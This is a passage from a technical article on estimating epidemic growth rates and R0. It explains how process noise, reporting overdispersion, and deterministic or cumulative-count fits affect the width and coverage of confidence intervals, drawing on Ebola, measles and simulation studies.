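In the running example, process noise and observation noise are equal when about 39 people are infectious. The outbreak grows from 10 infectious people to 1,000 in 23 days, so which kind of noise is larger can change within a month.

These shares are approximate because the process formula describes the number of people infectious at the end of the week, while the count covers people infected during the week. An exact calculation for the week's infections gives 2.04/I0 instead of 2.26/I0, and shares of 71%, 28% and 4%. The calculation also leaves out delays and, like the SIR model, assumes that people become infectious as soon as they are infected.

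So Taylor and colleagues' claim holds in this example because of κ. Chance events in transmission average out as the outbreak grows, but errors that affect many reports together do not. The larger κ is, the earlier observation noise overtakes process noise. With ρ = 0.2 and the running example's transmission, this happens at about 4 infectious people if κ has King and colleagues' value for Guinea, and at about 38 if it has their value for Sierra Leone.

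### Where the claim fails

If κ is instead 0, the health system finds each case independently, and the squared error from reporting is 1/(ρH). This shrinks in proportion to 1/I0, as the process error does, so with ρ = 0.5, process noise accounts for 87% of the total whether 10 or 10,000 people are infectious.

In this case the balance depends on ρ. If only 2% of infections are reported, the share of process noise is 22% at every outbreak size. Observation noise dominates because reporting is rare, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' remark, but the constant share doesn't support the idea that the balance shifts as an outbreak grows.

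Environmental stochasticity keeps the share of process noise from falling to zero as an outbreak grows, because it doesn't shrink as cases increase. If the logarithm of the transmission rate follows a random walk with σ = 0.02 per day, it adds about 0.007 to the squared error of a one-week forecast at every outbreak size. In a very large outbreak, the share of process noise then levels off at 13% with κ = 0.05 and at 42% with κ = 0.01. For a two-week forecast with κ = 0.05, environmental stochasticity contributes about 0.058, slightly more than the 0.05 from reporting.

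κ can also change as an outbreak grows, because outbreaks often spread to new districts with their own clinics and clerks. If ten districts of equal size each have κ = 0.05 and their reporting errors are independent, κ for the national total is only 0.005. An outbreak with 1,000 infectious people spread evenly over those districts then has a process share of 30%, the same as an outbreak with 100 infectious people in one district. But if every district sends its samples to the same laboratory, a failure there affects all of them, and κ for the national total may be barely lower than for a single district.

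Measles records suggest that reporting errors do partly average out. He, Ionides and King (2009), in *Plug-and-play inference for disease dynamics*, fitted a model to weekly reports from 20 towns and cities in England and Wales. Their measure of reporting overdispersion, which is on a different scale from κ, was 0.64 in Halesworth (population 2,000) and 0.12 in London (3.4 million). Their estimates of random variation in the transmission rate beyond demographic stochasticity had no clear relation to population size, and were 0.075 in Halesworth and 0.088 in London.

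In those towns, relative reporting noise fell with size but environmental stochasticity did not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. The evidence is indirect, because He and colleagues compared places where measles had circulated for years, and in an emerging outbreak cases may increase beyond what the reporting system can handle.

The table above describes errors that arise in a single week, but an estimate of r also contains errors from earlier weeks. In the outbreak that starts with 10 infectious people, process noise accounts for roughly 40% of the squared error in an estimate of r that compares the first week's count with the fifth week's. By the fifth week, process noise accounts for less than 2% of the error in a one-week forecast, but the estimate of r still reflects chance events in the early weeks, when few people were infectious.

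### Separating the two noises with one series

In the running example, cases should roughly quadruple in a week. Suppose an analyst expects 100 reported cases this week, and 150 appear. If the extra 50 come from process noise, more people are infected than expected, and next week's forecast should rise from about 400 to about 600. If they come from a reporting error, the forecast should stay near 400.

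In principle, the pattern of errors over time can distinguish these explanations. Let yₜ be the logarithm of the reported count in week t, pₜ the effect of process noise on that week's growth, and eₜ the reporting error. With constant ρ,

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = 7r + pₜ + eₜ − eₜ₋₁.

Each reporting error appears in two successive weekly changes, with opposite signs. A count that is too high makes growth look too fast that week and too slow the next. Successive changes therefore have a correlation of −1/2 if all the noise comes from independent reporting errors, and 0 if it all comes from independent process shocks.

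A new outbreak provides too few weeks of data to measure this correlation well. With eight weekly changes, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.35, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0 from −1/2. A mixture of process and reporting errors is harder to identify. When the two have equal variances, the correlation is −1/3, and distinguishing that from −1/2 using the correlation alone would take roughly 100 weeks of data.

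The pattern is also less clear in practice. A laboratory that stays closed for a month causes reporting errors that persist, much like process noise. In *Fast estimation of time-varying infectious disease transmission rates*, Jagan, deJonge and colleagues (2020) tested three methods on simulated measles data, by default 20 years of weekly counts. When they included reporting errors, they assumed by default that a quarter of infections were reported, after an average delay of two weeks. All three methods were sensitive to both process and observation error. They added a smoothing step to reduce the problem, but smoothing can also remove real, short-lived changes in transmission.

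King and colleagues' Ebola models show how process noise may be mistaken for observation noise. The researchers ran 500 simulations of each fitted model and measured the correlation between case counts in neighbouring weeks. In Guinea and Liberia, this correlation was much stronger in the real data than in nearly all the simulations, meaning that the real epidemic curves were smoother. One possible reason is that the model, which included demographic but not environmental stochasticity, attributed lasting changes in transmission to independent reporting errors and so overestimated κ. King and colleagues themselves point to local hotspots, which their model of a single well-mixed population could not represent.

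Removing process noise from the model hardly changed the estimates of κ. For Guinea, κ was 0.37 either way, and for Sierra Leone it was 0.038 with process noise and 0.04 without. Demographic stochasticity therefore explained little of the scatter. This comparison doesn't show how much of the rest came from reporting and how much from changes in transmission.

Other modellers explicitly treat overdispersion as a property of the model. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) combines two models of the same daily counts and gives each its own overdispersion parameter, because the models produce different amounts of variability. It also assumes that every case is detected and leaves out reporting delays. Since the overdispersion parameter changes with the choice of epidemic model, it cannot measure only how clinics report cases.

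Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count animals. They use state-space models, which, like the two-layer epidemic model, combine a hidden process with imperfect observations. *State-space models' dirty little secrets* (2015) shows that even simple versions with normally distributed errors can have estimation problems.

Ma and colleagues call methods that separate the two kinds of noise "extremely data-hungry" and say researchers usually reserve them for diseases that persist for years or decades. The measles study by He and colleagues had such data, in weekly reports starting in 1950. Nearly every child eventually caught measles, so the long-run total of reported cases showed what share of infections doctors had reported. A few weeks of Ebola counts do not show what share of infections was reported.

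King and colleagues fitted stochastic models to a much shorter outbreak, but they had to assume a value for ρ. The likelihood was almost the same for every value they tried, because ten initial infections with ρ = 0.2 produce the same expected counts as four with ρ = 0.5. They fixed ρ at 0.2 and noted that this choice did not affect the fit.

The choice of ρ affects how much process noise the model contains. If officials report 100 cases in a week, there were about 500 infections if ρ is 0.2 and about 200 if it is 0.5. With the running example's transmission, the relative error from one week of process noise is 17% with 500 infections and 26% with 200. A model with only demographic stochasticity can therefore appear to separate process noise from observation noise when the split depends largely on the assumed ρ.

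Some ambiguities would remain even if the counts contained no noise. *Identifiability and Observability in Epidemiological Models* (Hamelin, Iggidr and colleagues, 2020) shows that observed data cannot always determine an epidemic model's parameters, even when the model is simple and well known. For example, reported cases that grow at 0.225 per day fit an R0 of 2.12 if reporting is constant, and fit an R0 of 2 equally well if reporting doubles every 28 days.

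*Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) gives a more elaborate example, with two epidemics that each begin with 800 undetected and 100 detected infectious people. Their reproduction numbers are quite different, but differences in diagnosis exactly offset the differences in transmission, so both epidemics produce the same daily confirmed cases. More weeks of the same data would not distinguish them.

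Overdispersed reporting makes subtler features of an epidemic harder to detect. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) tested whether simulated case counts could identify a parameter for epidemic memory, the effect of an epidemic's past on its current rate of change. Under favourable conditions, the data still had to extend close to the epidemic peak. With realistic overdispersion, the estimates were unreliable even when the data covered the peak. The results are specific to that parameter and those simulations, but it is also difficult to estimate changes in both transmission and reporting from similar early counts.

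Attributing noise to the wrong source can also distort other estimates. When He and colleagues left out random changes in the transmission rate, their estimates of the latent and infectious periods became much shorter. Shorter periods meant fewer infectious people at any one time, which increased demographic stochasticity and let the model reproduce variation it otherwise could not. When the growth rate r is known, a similar error would make the estimate of R0 too low, because a shorter generation interval implies a lower R0 for the same r.

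### Evidence from outside the case counts

Researchers can measure ρ directly with a reporting study. Suppose a team visits every household in a sample of villages, tests for past infection, and finds 120 infected people, of whom 60 are on the official list. The estimate of ρ is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 0.59 if the cases are independent. To find out whether ρ is changing, the team would have to repeat the study, ideally in several districts. The differences between weeks and places would also help to estimate κ. But if the team visits only villages near a clinic, it may overestimate reporting in the rest of the country.

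A second, independent count of the same infections helps distinguish observation noise from process noise. Process noise affects both counts equally, because there is only one epidemic. If a hospital register and a laboratory register are meant to cover the same cases but their counts differ, the difference must come from observation noise. The comparison is less informative if both registers contain the same errors, for instance because neither includes patients who die at home.

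Contact tracers can estimate how many people each case infects and how long the generation interval is, which helps determine how much process noise to expect. They also find infections that routine surveillance missed. If many new patients have no known link to an earlier case, some chains of infection have probably gone undetected, although some patients may not remember or disclose a contact.

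Colaneri and colleagues note that their method could include sewage measurements if researchers know how those measurements depend on the number of infectious people. They left this extension for future work. Early in an outbreak of a new disease, the relation between sewage measurements and infectious people may be as uncertain as ρ.

Bayesian analysts can include outside evidence through a prior distribution. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026), for example, places a prior on the share of infections detected in each age group. When the case counts contain little information about this share, ρ, the posterior will stay close to the prior. A narrow prior will then make the result look precise, even if it was chosen for convenience and not based on a good reporting study.

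Case counts can be much more informative about the unobserved part of an epidemic once the main parameters are known. Ouabo Kamkumo and colleagues simulated COVID-19 using a model whose most important parameters had already been calibrated with German data. In their simulations, the extended Kalman filter, which updates its estimates with each new observation, soon tracked the number of undetected infections accurately, even from a poor starting estimate.

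Forecasters seldom have that advantage at the start of an outbreak, but they can repeat the analysis with several plausible values of ρ and κ, and with reporting that rises or falls over time. If the estimate of R0 stays near 2 when ρ is constant but ranges from 1.88 to 2.12 when ρ may halve or double in a month, a reporting study would be more useful than another week of case counts.

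## Why deterministic fits give intervals that are too narrow

An analyst with a short series of counts will often fit a smooth curve to it, such as an exponential or the output of a deterministic SEIR model. The best-fitting curve gives the estimate of r or R0, and the scatter of the counts around that curve determines the interval.

A deterministic model leaves out chance in transmission, so it attributes every gap between the curve and the observed counts to observation noise. The usual likelihood also assumes that these gaps are independent, although gaps caused by process noise persist from week to week. The fit therefore counts one chance event as several pieces of evidence, which makes the interval too narrow.

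Suppose that in the third week of the running example, a few patients happen to infect more people than usual, leaving 10% more people infectious than expected. The counts for the next three weeks will then also be about 10% higher. If each of these counts alone favours a higher growth rate by a factor of 2.5, a deterministic fit multiplies the three factors and gets about 16. But the same chance infections raised all three counts, so together they provide little more evidence than one count alone.

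For the SIR model, we can calculate how much wider the interval should be. If the data cover several doubling times, fitting an exponential curve to daily counts with Poisson errors gives a standard error for r of about r/√N, where N is the number of reported cases. In the running example, r is 0.2, so with 10,000 cases the standard error is 0.2/100 = 0.002. Because R0 = 1 + 5r, the standard error for R0 is 0.01, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.02.

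Now suppose that health workers report every case, so that all the noise comes from demographic stochasticity. To find how much the estimates really vary between epidemics, add up the effect of each chance infection and recovery on later counts, and so on the slope of the fitted curve. The true standard error turns out to be larger than the reported one by a factor of

F = (R0 + 1)/(R0 − 1).

In the running example, F is 3. The interval should be plus or minus 0.06, but the reported interval is narrower and contains the true R0 in only about 49% of epidemics. Chance variation in the first few days has little effect on the estimate, because the fit can shift the whole curve up or down to match it. A chance increase later on raises only the later counts, which looks the same as faster growth.

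Deterministic fits underestimate the width of the interval more for diseases that spread slowly. If R0 is 1.29, the low end of Epiforecasts' range for the 2026 Ebola epidemic, the interval should be almost eight times as wide. If R0 is 3.06, the high end, it should be about twice as wide.

### Why worse data give more honest intervals

Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of deterministic fits on 1,000 simulated SEIR epidemics in a population of a million. They fitted four smooth curves by maximum likelihood, with Poisson errors. The first was an exponential. The second, a logistic curve, allows for growth that slows as susceptible people run out. The third, the Richards curve, adds a parameter for how abruptly growth slows. The fourth, a delayed logistic, allows for the time between infection and death.

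When the data included every case, coverage was poor for all four curves. The estimates were centred close to the true growth rate, but the intervals were too narrow. When the data included only 2% of cases, coverage was much better. For data that ended near the epidemic's peak, it was very close to 95% with the Richards curve and about 90% with the logistic and delayed logistic curves.

When 98% of cases go unreported at random, a deterministic fit gives a worse estimate but a better calibrated interval. Random under-reporting is the kind of noise the fit assumes, so the interval allows for it correctly. Once there is enough of this noise, the process noise that the fit neglects hardly matters.

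The SIR calculation shows the same effect. If each infection is counted independently with probability ρ, the true squared standard error is 1 + ρ(F² − 1) times the reported one, which is 1 + 8ρ in the running example. The table applies this formula to an outbreak of 10,000 infections.

| Reporting probability | Reported 95% interval for R0 | Interval needed | Coverage of reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
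| 100% | ± 0.020 | ± 0.059 | 49% |
| 50% | ± 0.028 | ± 0.062 | 62% |
| 20% | ± 0.044 | ± 0.071 | 78% |
| 2% | ± 0.139 | ± 0.149 | 93% |

The reported interval is seven times wider in the bottom row than in the top row, but the interval the analyst needs is only two and a half times wider.

A deterministic fit can still give intervals that are too narrow when the reporting probability is low. With R0 = 1.29 and 2% reporting, the same calculation gives coverage of 81%. Ma and colleagues also kept the transmission rate constant in their simulations, which leaves out environmental stochasticity. The error from environmental stochasticity does not shrink as cases accumulate, but the Poisson interval does, so in a large enough outbreak the interval would be too narrow even with 2% reporting.

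The choice of curve affects coverage too. Ma and colleagues also fitted curves to simulated daily deaths, assuming that 2% of infected people die. When the data ended near the peak, coverage was 88% with the Richards curve and 84% with the delayed logistic, but much lower with the plain logistic. The delayed logistic's intervals were much narrower than the Richards curve's, so widening the intervals is not the only way to improve coverage.

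### The separate damage from cumulative counts

Fitting to cumulative counts makes intervals too narrow even without process noise, because each total includes every earlier error. If a clerk enters 20 cases too many in the third week, every later total is also 20 too high until somebody corrects it. A fit that assumes the totals are independent treats this one mistake as a new error every week.

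The running example has 1,000 reported cases, and we assume for now that transmission involves no chance. Fitting an exponential curve to the daily counts gives an interval for R0 of plus or minus 0.06, which is correct. If an analyst instead fits the curve to the cumulative totals published each day, with Poisson errors, the reported interval is plus or minus 0.03. This estimate is less accurate, so its interval should be plus or minus 0.08. The reported interval contains the true R0 about 46% of the time. If the health ministry published its totals twice a day instead of once, the interval would shrink by a further 30%, even though the ministry had found no more cases.

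King and colleagues tested deterministic fits to weekly counts and to running totals. They simulated stochastic SEIR epidemics with parameters chosen to resemble Ebola in Guinea. Their appendix lists an R0 of 1.4, a reporting probability (ρ) of 0.2 and ten people infected at the start. They ran 500 simulations of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting overdispersion (κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.5). They then fitted the deterministic version of the model to each kind of data, estimating R0, ρ and κ and fixing everything else at its true value.

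Individual estimates of R0 were often far from the true value, but they showed little bias with either kind of data. Weekly counts and cumulative totals both grow at a rate that depends on R0, so on average either gives roughly the right answer. The intervals were much narrower with the totals than with the weekly counts, and the nominal 99% intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time. King and colleagues also tried ordinary least squares, a common method that assumes errors of constant size, and again found coverage far below the nominal level.

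They give three reasons for the overconfidence:

- The fit ignores the dependence between successive errors in the totals.
- It greatly underestimates κ, because a running total is smooth even when the weekly counts are not.
- It leaves out process noise, so the uncertainty in its forecasts grows too slowly.

The last of these concerns forecasts more than the interval for R0. The second can be checked with rough figures. With an R0 of 1.4 and King and colleagues' incubation and infectious periods, cases grow by about 14% a week, and the latest week makes up about an eighth of the total. If the latest count is 20% too high, the total is therefore only 2.5% too high. Over the whole series, a κ of 0.2 in the weekly counts looks like a κ of about 0.013 in the totals. The curve then passes very close to the data, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sign that the model is good.

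These simulations compare two kinds of data, but the fitted model is deterministic in both. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model, King and colleagues fitted deterministic and stochastic models to weekly counts and to totals from the West African epidemic. For Liberia, the 95% interval for R0 was 1.7 to 2.2 with weekly counts and 1.9 to 2.1 with totals, whichever model they used. For Guinea, the estimate of κ fell from 0.37 with weekly counts to 0.024 or less with totals.

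In these fits, the visible errors in the R0 intervals came almost entirely from using cumulative counts and very little from leaving out process noise. But the fits were a mild test of the deterministic model, because the only process noise in the stochastic model was demographic stochasticity. If κ absorbs lasting changes in transmission in both models, both intervals could be too narrow.

Process noise matters more in the forecasts. King and colleagues projected Ebola cases in Sierra Leone 13 weeks ahead and drew a band around each projection that contained 95% of the model's simulations. The band from the deterministic model, fitted to totals, was narrow and did not widen as it should have. The band from the stochastic model, fitted to weekly counts, was much wider and kept widening. The deterministic band included parameter uncertainty and observation noise, but it understated both and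 included no process noise. Because the two forecasts differ in both model and data, the difference between the bands shows the combined effect of both.

Analysts who published during the West Africa Ebola epidemic often used cumulative counts. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 modelling publications and found 16 single-country estimates of R0 that used case data and had 95% intervals. Eleven used cumulative counts and five used separate counts, typically weekly. The median interval was about 85% narrower with cumulative counts.

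That difference is larger than the one King and colleagues found when they changed only the data, and it may have other causes. The 16 estimates came from a few studies that differed in method, country and date. Deterministic methods also gave narrower intervals than stochastic ones, but all the deterministic results came from one study, so Chretien and colleagues could not tell whether the method was responsible. The review's results are consistent with the simulations but are not strong evidence on their own.

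Ma and colleagues found the same problem with deaths. When they fitted their curves to cumulative deaths instead of daily deaths, coverage was much lower for every curve.

There is little reason to fit cumulative counts, because an analyst can subtract each total from the next without losing information. Official revisions can make some of these differences wrong or even negative, but the same revisions would also affect a fit to the totals, where they are harder to notice.

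### Noise of the right size can still be wrong

*Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models* (Mattamira and Prosper Feldman, 2025) shows why assuming more observation noise can fail to repair a deterministic fit. The paper examines a common way of judging how precisely data determine a model's parameters. An analyst fits a deterministic curve, creates many noisy copies by adding independent random noise to each point, refits the model to each copy, and uses the spread of the new estimates as the uncertainty.

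They simulated stochastic SIR epidemics in a population of 1,000, using 16 combinations of transmission and recovery rates with R0 between 1.2 and 14.3. One combination has the same rates as the running example. They ran 100 epidemics for each combination and assumed that the analyst knows exactly how many people are infectious each day, so all the noise was process noise. They then counted how often a 68% confidence region contained the true transmission and recovery rates.

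| How the method generates noise | Coverage across 16 settings | Coverage with the running example's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% of each value | 0–28% | 1% |
| Independent, 20% of each value | 1–74% | 4% |
| Independent, resampled from stochastic epidemics | 0–5% | 5% |
| Full stochastic simulation | 63–77% | 75% |
| Deterministic curve, shifted and rescaled at random | 60–79% | 78% |

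With 100 epidemics per setting, a coverage figure near 68% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so stochastic simulation performed about as well as one could expect. Independent noise of 10% never brought coverage close to an acceptable level. In one setting with an R0 of 2.86, the noise had to exceed roughly 80% of each value before coverage was acceptable, which is larger than any realistic measurement error.

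The failure of resampled noise is the most informative. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman measured the gaps between stochastic epidemics and the deterministic curve, and grouped them by the epidemic's size and whether it had peaked. They then drew gaps at random from the matching group and added them to the curve. This gave the noise a realistic spread and skew at each stage of the epidemic, yet coverage never rose above 5%.

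The resampled noise lacks persistence. If a real epidemic runs 30% above the curve for 25 days, a model fitted to it will have noticeably different parameters. Resampling instead draws 25 independent gaps that are also typically 30%, but some are above the curve and some below. These gaps mostly cancel, so their average is typically only about 6% from zero. Every refit therefore gives nearly the same parameters, and the confidence region is tiny.

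The last row of the table supports this explanation. For that method, Mattamira and Prosper Feldman shifted the smooth deterministic curve earlier or later by a random amount and multiplied its height by a random factor. Each synthetic epidemic had only these two random numbers and no day-to-day noise, yet coverage was about as good as with full stochastic simulation. The method does not completely replace stochastic simulation, because they used stochastic simulations to get the sizes of the shifts.

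These were whole epidemics in a small population, where process noise is strongest, and the data had no reporting errors to mask it. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman accept that independent noise may be adequate for a disease that spreads fast in a large population. An early outbreak may also have few infectious people, even in a large country, but its reporting errors will usually be much larger than in their test.

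### When the fit mistakes chance for a real change

Ma and colleagues and King and colleagues found little bias in models with one fixed growth rate or R0. But if a deterministic model lets transmission vary over time, process noise can distort the estimates as well as the intervals. The model leaves out chance variation in transmission, so a chance rise or fall in infections may appear in the fit as a change in the disease's ability to spread.

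In *The Signal is Not Flushed Away*, Goldstein, Parker and colleagues (2025) show this with simulated measurements of virus in wastewater. They compared deterministic and stochastic versions of the same model for estimating the effective reproduction number, the number of people a newly infected person would infect under current conditions, including any immunity. Both versions allowed this number to change every week. They simulated 100 epidemics for each scenario, in populations of 500 to 2,000 people with 10 to 40 infected at the start.

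The deterministic version was less accurate than the stochastic version and had narrower intervals. Its 80% intervals contained the true value less often, and its estimates rose and fell too dramatically. The stochastic version's median coverage was also slightly below 80%. Goldstein and colleagues suspect this is partly because both versions simplified how much virus people shed over an infection.

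A similar difference appeared in real data from student housing at the University of California, Irvine, in 2022. The deterministic model estimated steeper rises in transmission, and its intervals for the reproduction number were occasionally entirely above 1, which would imply that the epidemic was growing. The stochastic model's 95% intervals were never entirely above 1. Nobody knows the true reproduction numbers, but a health officer who relied on the deterministic model would have seen stronger evidence of an outbreak.

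Chance can also look like a difference between places. Romero-Severson, Ribeiro and Castro (2018), in *Noise Is Not Error*, fitted a simple growth model to the first ten weeks of Ebola in separate counties of West Africa. They allowed each county to have its own growth rate, and allowed for overdispersed reporting. They then compared a deterministic and a stochastic version:

| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
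|---|---|---|
| Mean growth rate per week (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.53–0.73) | 0.59 (0.52–0.67) |
| Standard deviation between counties (95% interval) | 0.16 (0.11–0.25) | 0.03 (0–0.15) |
| Share of variation due to real differences between counties | 88% | 21% |

The stochastic model also fitted the data better. Under the deterministic model, Ebola appeared to spread at clearly different rates in different counties, and an official might reasonably have asked what the worst counties were doing wrong. The stochastic fit showed that chance could account for most of the variation between counties. The counties may still have differed, but the early counts contained little evidence that they did.

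Romero-Severson and colleagues simulated epidemics with known growth rates and found that the deterministic model consistently overestimated the differences between places. Adding more places or using longer series did not correct this error, and the model's intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

In the table, though, the deterministic interval for the mean growth rate is slightly wider than the stochastic one, contrary to the general argument. A plausible reason is that data from many counties show how much outbreaks vary, which a single national series cannot. The deterministic model wrongly attributes that variation to the counties themselves, but still includes it in the uncertainty of the mean.

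### When a deterministic fit is good enough

The best argument for deterministic fits is that their point estimates are often good. Someone who needs only a first estimate of the growth rate, not its uncertainty, may lose little by ignoring process noise. Ma and colleagues add that simple curves are quick to fit and do not require an analyst to know how a new disease spreads. Grouping daily data into weeks barely changed their estimates, so the method also suits the weekly reports that many health authorities publish.

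Speed is a weaker argument for deterministic fits than it used to be. In 2015, King and colleagues needed about 21 processor-hours for their deterministic fits to the West African data. Their stochastic fits, which used particle filtering, needed about 360 processor-hours, but a cluster of 100 processors finished them in 3.6 hours. For models with many parameters or several populations, however, Romero-Severson and colleagues expect stochastic fitting to take too much computing in most cases.

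Ma suggests keeping the deterministic curve but replacing the Poisson distribution with an overdispersed one, such as the negative binomial, to compensate for the missing process noise. This change is simple, and the extra scatter widens the interval. However, it does not make the errors persist, so Mattamira and Prosper Feldman's results give reason to doubt that it can fully correct the problem.

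In *Fitting mechanistic epidemic models to data*, Li, Dushoff and Bolker (2018) simulated 100 short epidemics with overdispersion in both transmission and reporting, fitted several models to the first ten time steps, and forecast the next five. Models without overdispersion gave intervals that were too narrow for every quantity. With overdispersion only in reporting, 90% intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time for most parameters, and Li and colleagues describe the negative binomial version as relatively robust. Models with overdispersion only in transmission did at least as well as the model with both.

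Every model that Li and colleagues fitted included ordinary chance in who becomes infected, as they point out. Their results suggest that it matters fairly little where an analyst puts extra variation, provided the model already has some process noise. The results do not quite justify using a deterministic curve with a negative binomial distribution.

Many researchers still develop and compare methods without process noise. Jang, Candan and Chowell (2026), in *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models*, tested four methods that estimate parameters by comparing data with simulations, three of them using neural networks. In all three of their epidemic models, infections follow deterministic equations and only reporting is random. On simulated SEIR data, the 95% prediction intervals of one neural method contained about 97% of the counts. But the simulated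 epidemics had no process noise either, so the test could not measure the effect of leaving it out of the model.

On real counts from San Francisco's 1918 influenza epidemic, the 95% intervals of two neural methods contained only 87% of the observations. Missing process noise might be one reason, but it cannot be the only one, because the method without a neural network used the same deterministic model and its much wider intervals contained every observation. Jang and colleagues list the restriction to deterministic models as a limitation and cite work that has applied one of these neural methods to stochastic epidemics.

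King and colleagues recommend that analysts never fit models to cumulative counts and that they avoid deterministic forecasts. The first rule should have almost no exceptions, because weekly counts are easy to calculate from the totals and fitting to totals is harmful in any outbreak. The case against deterministic estimates of R0 depends more on circumstances. A deterministic interval may be nearly right if health workers find one case in fifty, the transmission rate is steady, and R0 is around 2. It may be several times too narrow if they find most cases or if R0 is close to 1.

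Forecasters seldom know which of these situations they are in. To find out, they can simulate stochastic epidemics with the estimated parameters and a plausible reporting probability, fit the deterministic curve to each, and count how many of the intervals contain the R0 used in the simulations. If only half do, the interval from the real data is probably also too narrow.

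## Intervals for R0 that allow for both kinds of noise

Before choosing a method, an analyst has to decide whether the interval should describe how fast this particular outbreak grew or the underlying R0.

Suppose that in the running example the number of infectious people rises from 50 to 980 in two weeks, and that we know both numbers exactly. The realised growth rate is ln(980/50)/14, or 0.213 per day, but the underlying growth rate is still uncertain. With 50 infectious people at the start, chance in transmission gives the two-week growth rate a standard deviation of about 0.017 per day, so any underlying rate between about 0.18 and 0.25 could easily have produced the same rise. Under the formula R0 = 1 + rT, that range corresponds to an R0 of 1.9 to 2.2.

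A hospital manager who asks how quickly infections rose last month needs only the realised rate. The interval for that rate has to allow for errors in the counts, but not for process noise. A ministry that wants to know how much transmission to prevent needs the underlying R0. A forecaster also needs R0, because chance variation in last month's transmission doesn't predict next month's. An interval for R0 has to allow for both count errors and process noise.

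### The narrowest possible interval

Even perfect data leave R0 uncertain. Suppose investigators record every infection, B in all, and know at every moment how many people are infectious. Let A be the total time that people have spent infectious, in person-days. Each person-day produces β infections on average, so the log-likelihood is

B ln β − βA,

plus terms that do not depend on β. It peaks at β = B/A, which is simply infections divided by person-days. Its second derivative there is −B/β², which gives a standard error of β/√B. If the mean infectious period T is known, R0 = βT has the same relative standard error:

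1/√B.

The table shows what this means when the estimate of R0 is 2. To get each interval, multiply and divide the estimate by e^(1.96/√B).

| Infections observed | Relative standard error | 95% interval for R0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 1.1–3.7 |
| 50 | 14% | 1.5–2.6 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6–2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 1.88–2.13 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.96–2.04 |

In *Estimating transmission parameters from stochastic epidemic models using survival analysis techniques*, Putter, Lu and Wallinga (2026) applied the same formula to a simulated SIR epidemic with 974 infections. They estimated the transmission rate at 1.99, with an interval of 1.87 to 2.12; the true rate was 2. *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community* (2020) derives the corresponding result for large populations. It presents such results as the best that complete data allow, and notes that investigators rarely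 have such data.

So 1/√B sets a lower limit on the width of an interval, and any published interval can be quickly checked against it. For example, the earlier deterministic fit to 10,000 fully reported cases gave an interval of plus or minus 0.02, but the lower limit is plus or minus 0.04. The correct interval for that fit was plus or minus 0.06, which is wider than the limit because daily counts contain less information than complete records of who was infectious and when.

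The floor is higher if investigators know less, or if some people are much more infectious than others. Suppose they know how many people each of n cases infected, but not how long each case was infectious. With offspring dispersion k, the number infected by one case has variance R0 + R0²/k. The average over n cases therefore has a squared relative error of (1/R0 + 1/k)/n. Since n cases infect B = nR0 people, this equals

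(1 + R0/k)/B.

In the running example, R0 is 2 and k is 1, so the squared error is 3/B instead of 1/B. The difference comes from variation in how long people stay infectious, which the investigators could have allowed for if they had recorded those durations. With k = 0.1, the squared error is 21/B, so a thousand infections determine R0 about as well as 48 would at the original floor of 1/B.

None of these formulas includes environmental stochasticity. If the transmission rate varies from week to week, data on an extra thousand infections from the same few weeks add little information about its long-run average.

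### Simulating outbreaks for each candidate R0

Taylor and colleagues developed a way to include process noise without a complicated likelihood. They simulate what would have happened under many different values of R0, and keep the values that could plausibly have produced the growth they saw:

1. Choose a candidate R0 and simulate 10,000 stochastic outbreaks with it.
2. Discard those that die out too early to resemble the real one.
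3. Fit an exponential curve to each remaining outbreak, in exactly the same way as to the real data, and record its growth rate.
4. Keep the candidate if the real growth rate lies within the central 95% of the simulated rates.
5. Repeat for other candidates. The interval runs from the lowest R0 kept to the highest.

If the model is right, this interval has the correct coverage almost by definition. The real outbreak is a random draw from the outbreaks that the true R0 can produce, so its growth rate falls within the central 95% of their growth rates 95% of the time. Whenever it does, the true R0 is among the values kept.

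Taylor and colleagues measure growth by the characteristic time, 1/r, which is the time cases take to multiply by e (about 2.7). Their first test used a model of Ebola with an extra group for people who have died but have not yet been buried and can still infect others. The mean latent period was 11 days and the mean infectious period was 6 days. In the model, 70% of infected people died, and they were buried an average of 4 days after death. A deterministic version of this model has a characteristic time of 21 days.

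Each of 10,000 simulations started with one infectious person. About 58% reached 50 cases, and growth in these was measured over the following 42 days. The median characteristic time was 20.7 days, very close to the deterministic value, but the central 95% of outbreaks ranged from 17.0 to 30.1 days. This range corresponds to doubling times of 12 to 21 days for the same disease. The simulated data contained no reporting errors, and measurement began only after 50 cases, when the most erratic phase was over.

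Taylor and colleagues then worked backwards from a mock outbreak with an observed characteristic time of 20 days. Expected times from 16.6 to 27.9 days were compatible with that observation. They therefore estimated R0 at 2.10, with an interval of 1.80 to 2.45.

This result is reasonable given the floor. An outbreak that passes 50 cases and then grows for two characteristic times has about 320 further infections, which would give an interval of roughly 1.88 to 2.34 with complete records. Taylor and colleagues' interval is about 1.4 times as wide because they used only the growth rate.

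Using cumulative counts does little harm here, though it did harm the deterministic fits that King and colleagues tested, because the width of the interval comes from differences between simulated outbreaks, not from how closely a curve fits any one of them. Taylor and colleagues got characteristic times of 17.0 to 30.1 days from cumulative counts and 16.6 to 28.5 days from daily counts.

They call their intervals a lower bound because they leave out reporting errors. An analyst could include these errors by applying a reporting probability ρ and overdispersion κ to the simulated infections before the third step. For example, suppose the mock outbreak has six weekly counts with κ = 0.05, and the analyst fits a straight line to their logarithms. Reporting errors then give the growth rate a standard error of about 0.008 per day, compared with about 0.006 from process noise. Combining the two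 widens the interval for R0 from 1.80–2.45 to about 1.6–2.6.

### Why the published Ebola intervals disagree

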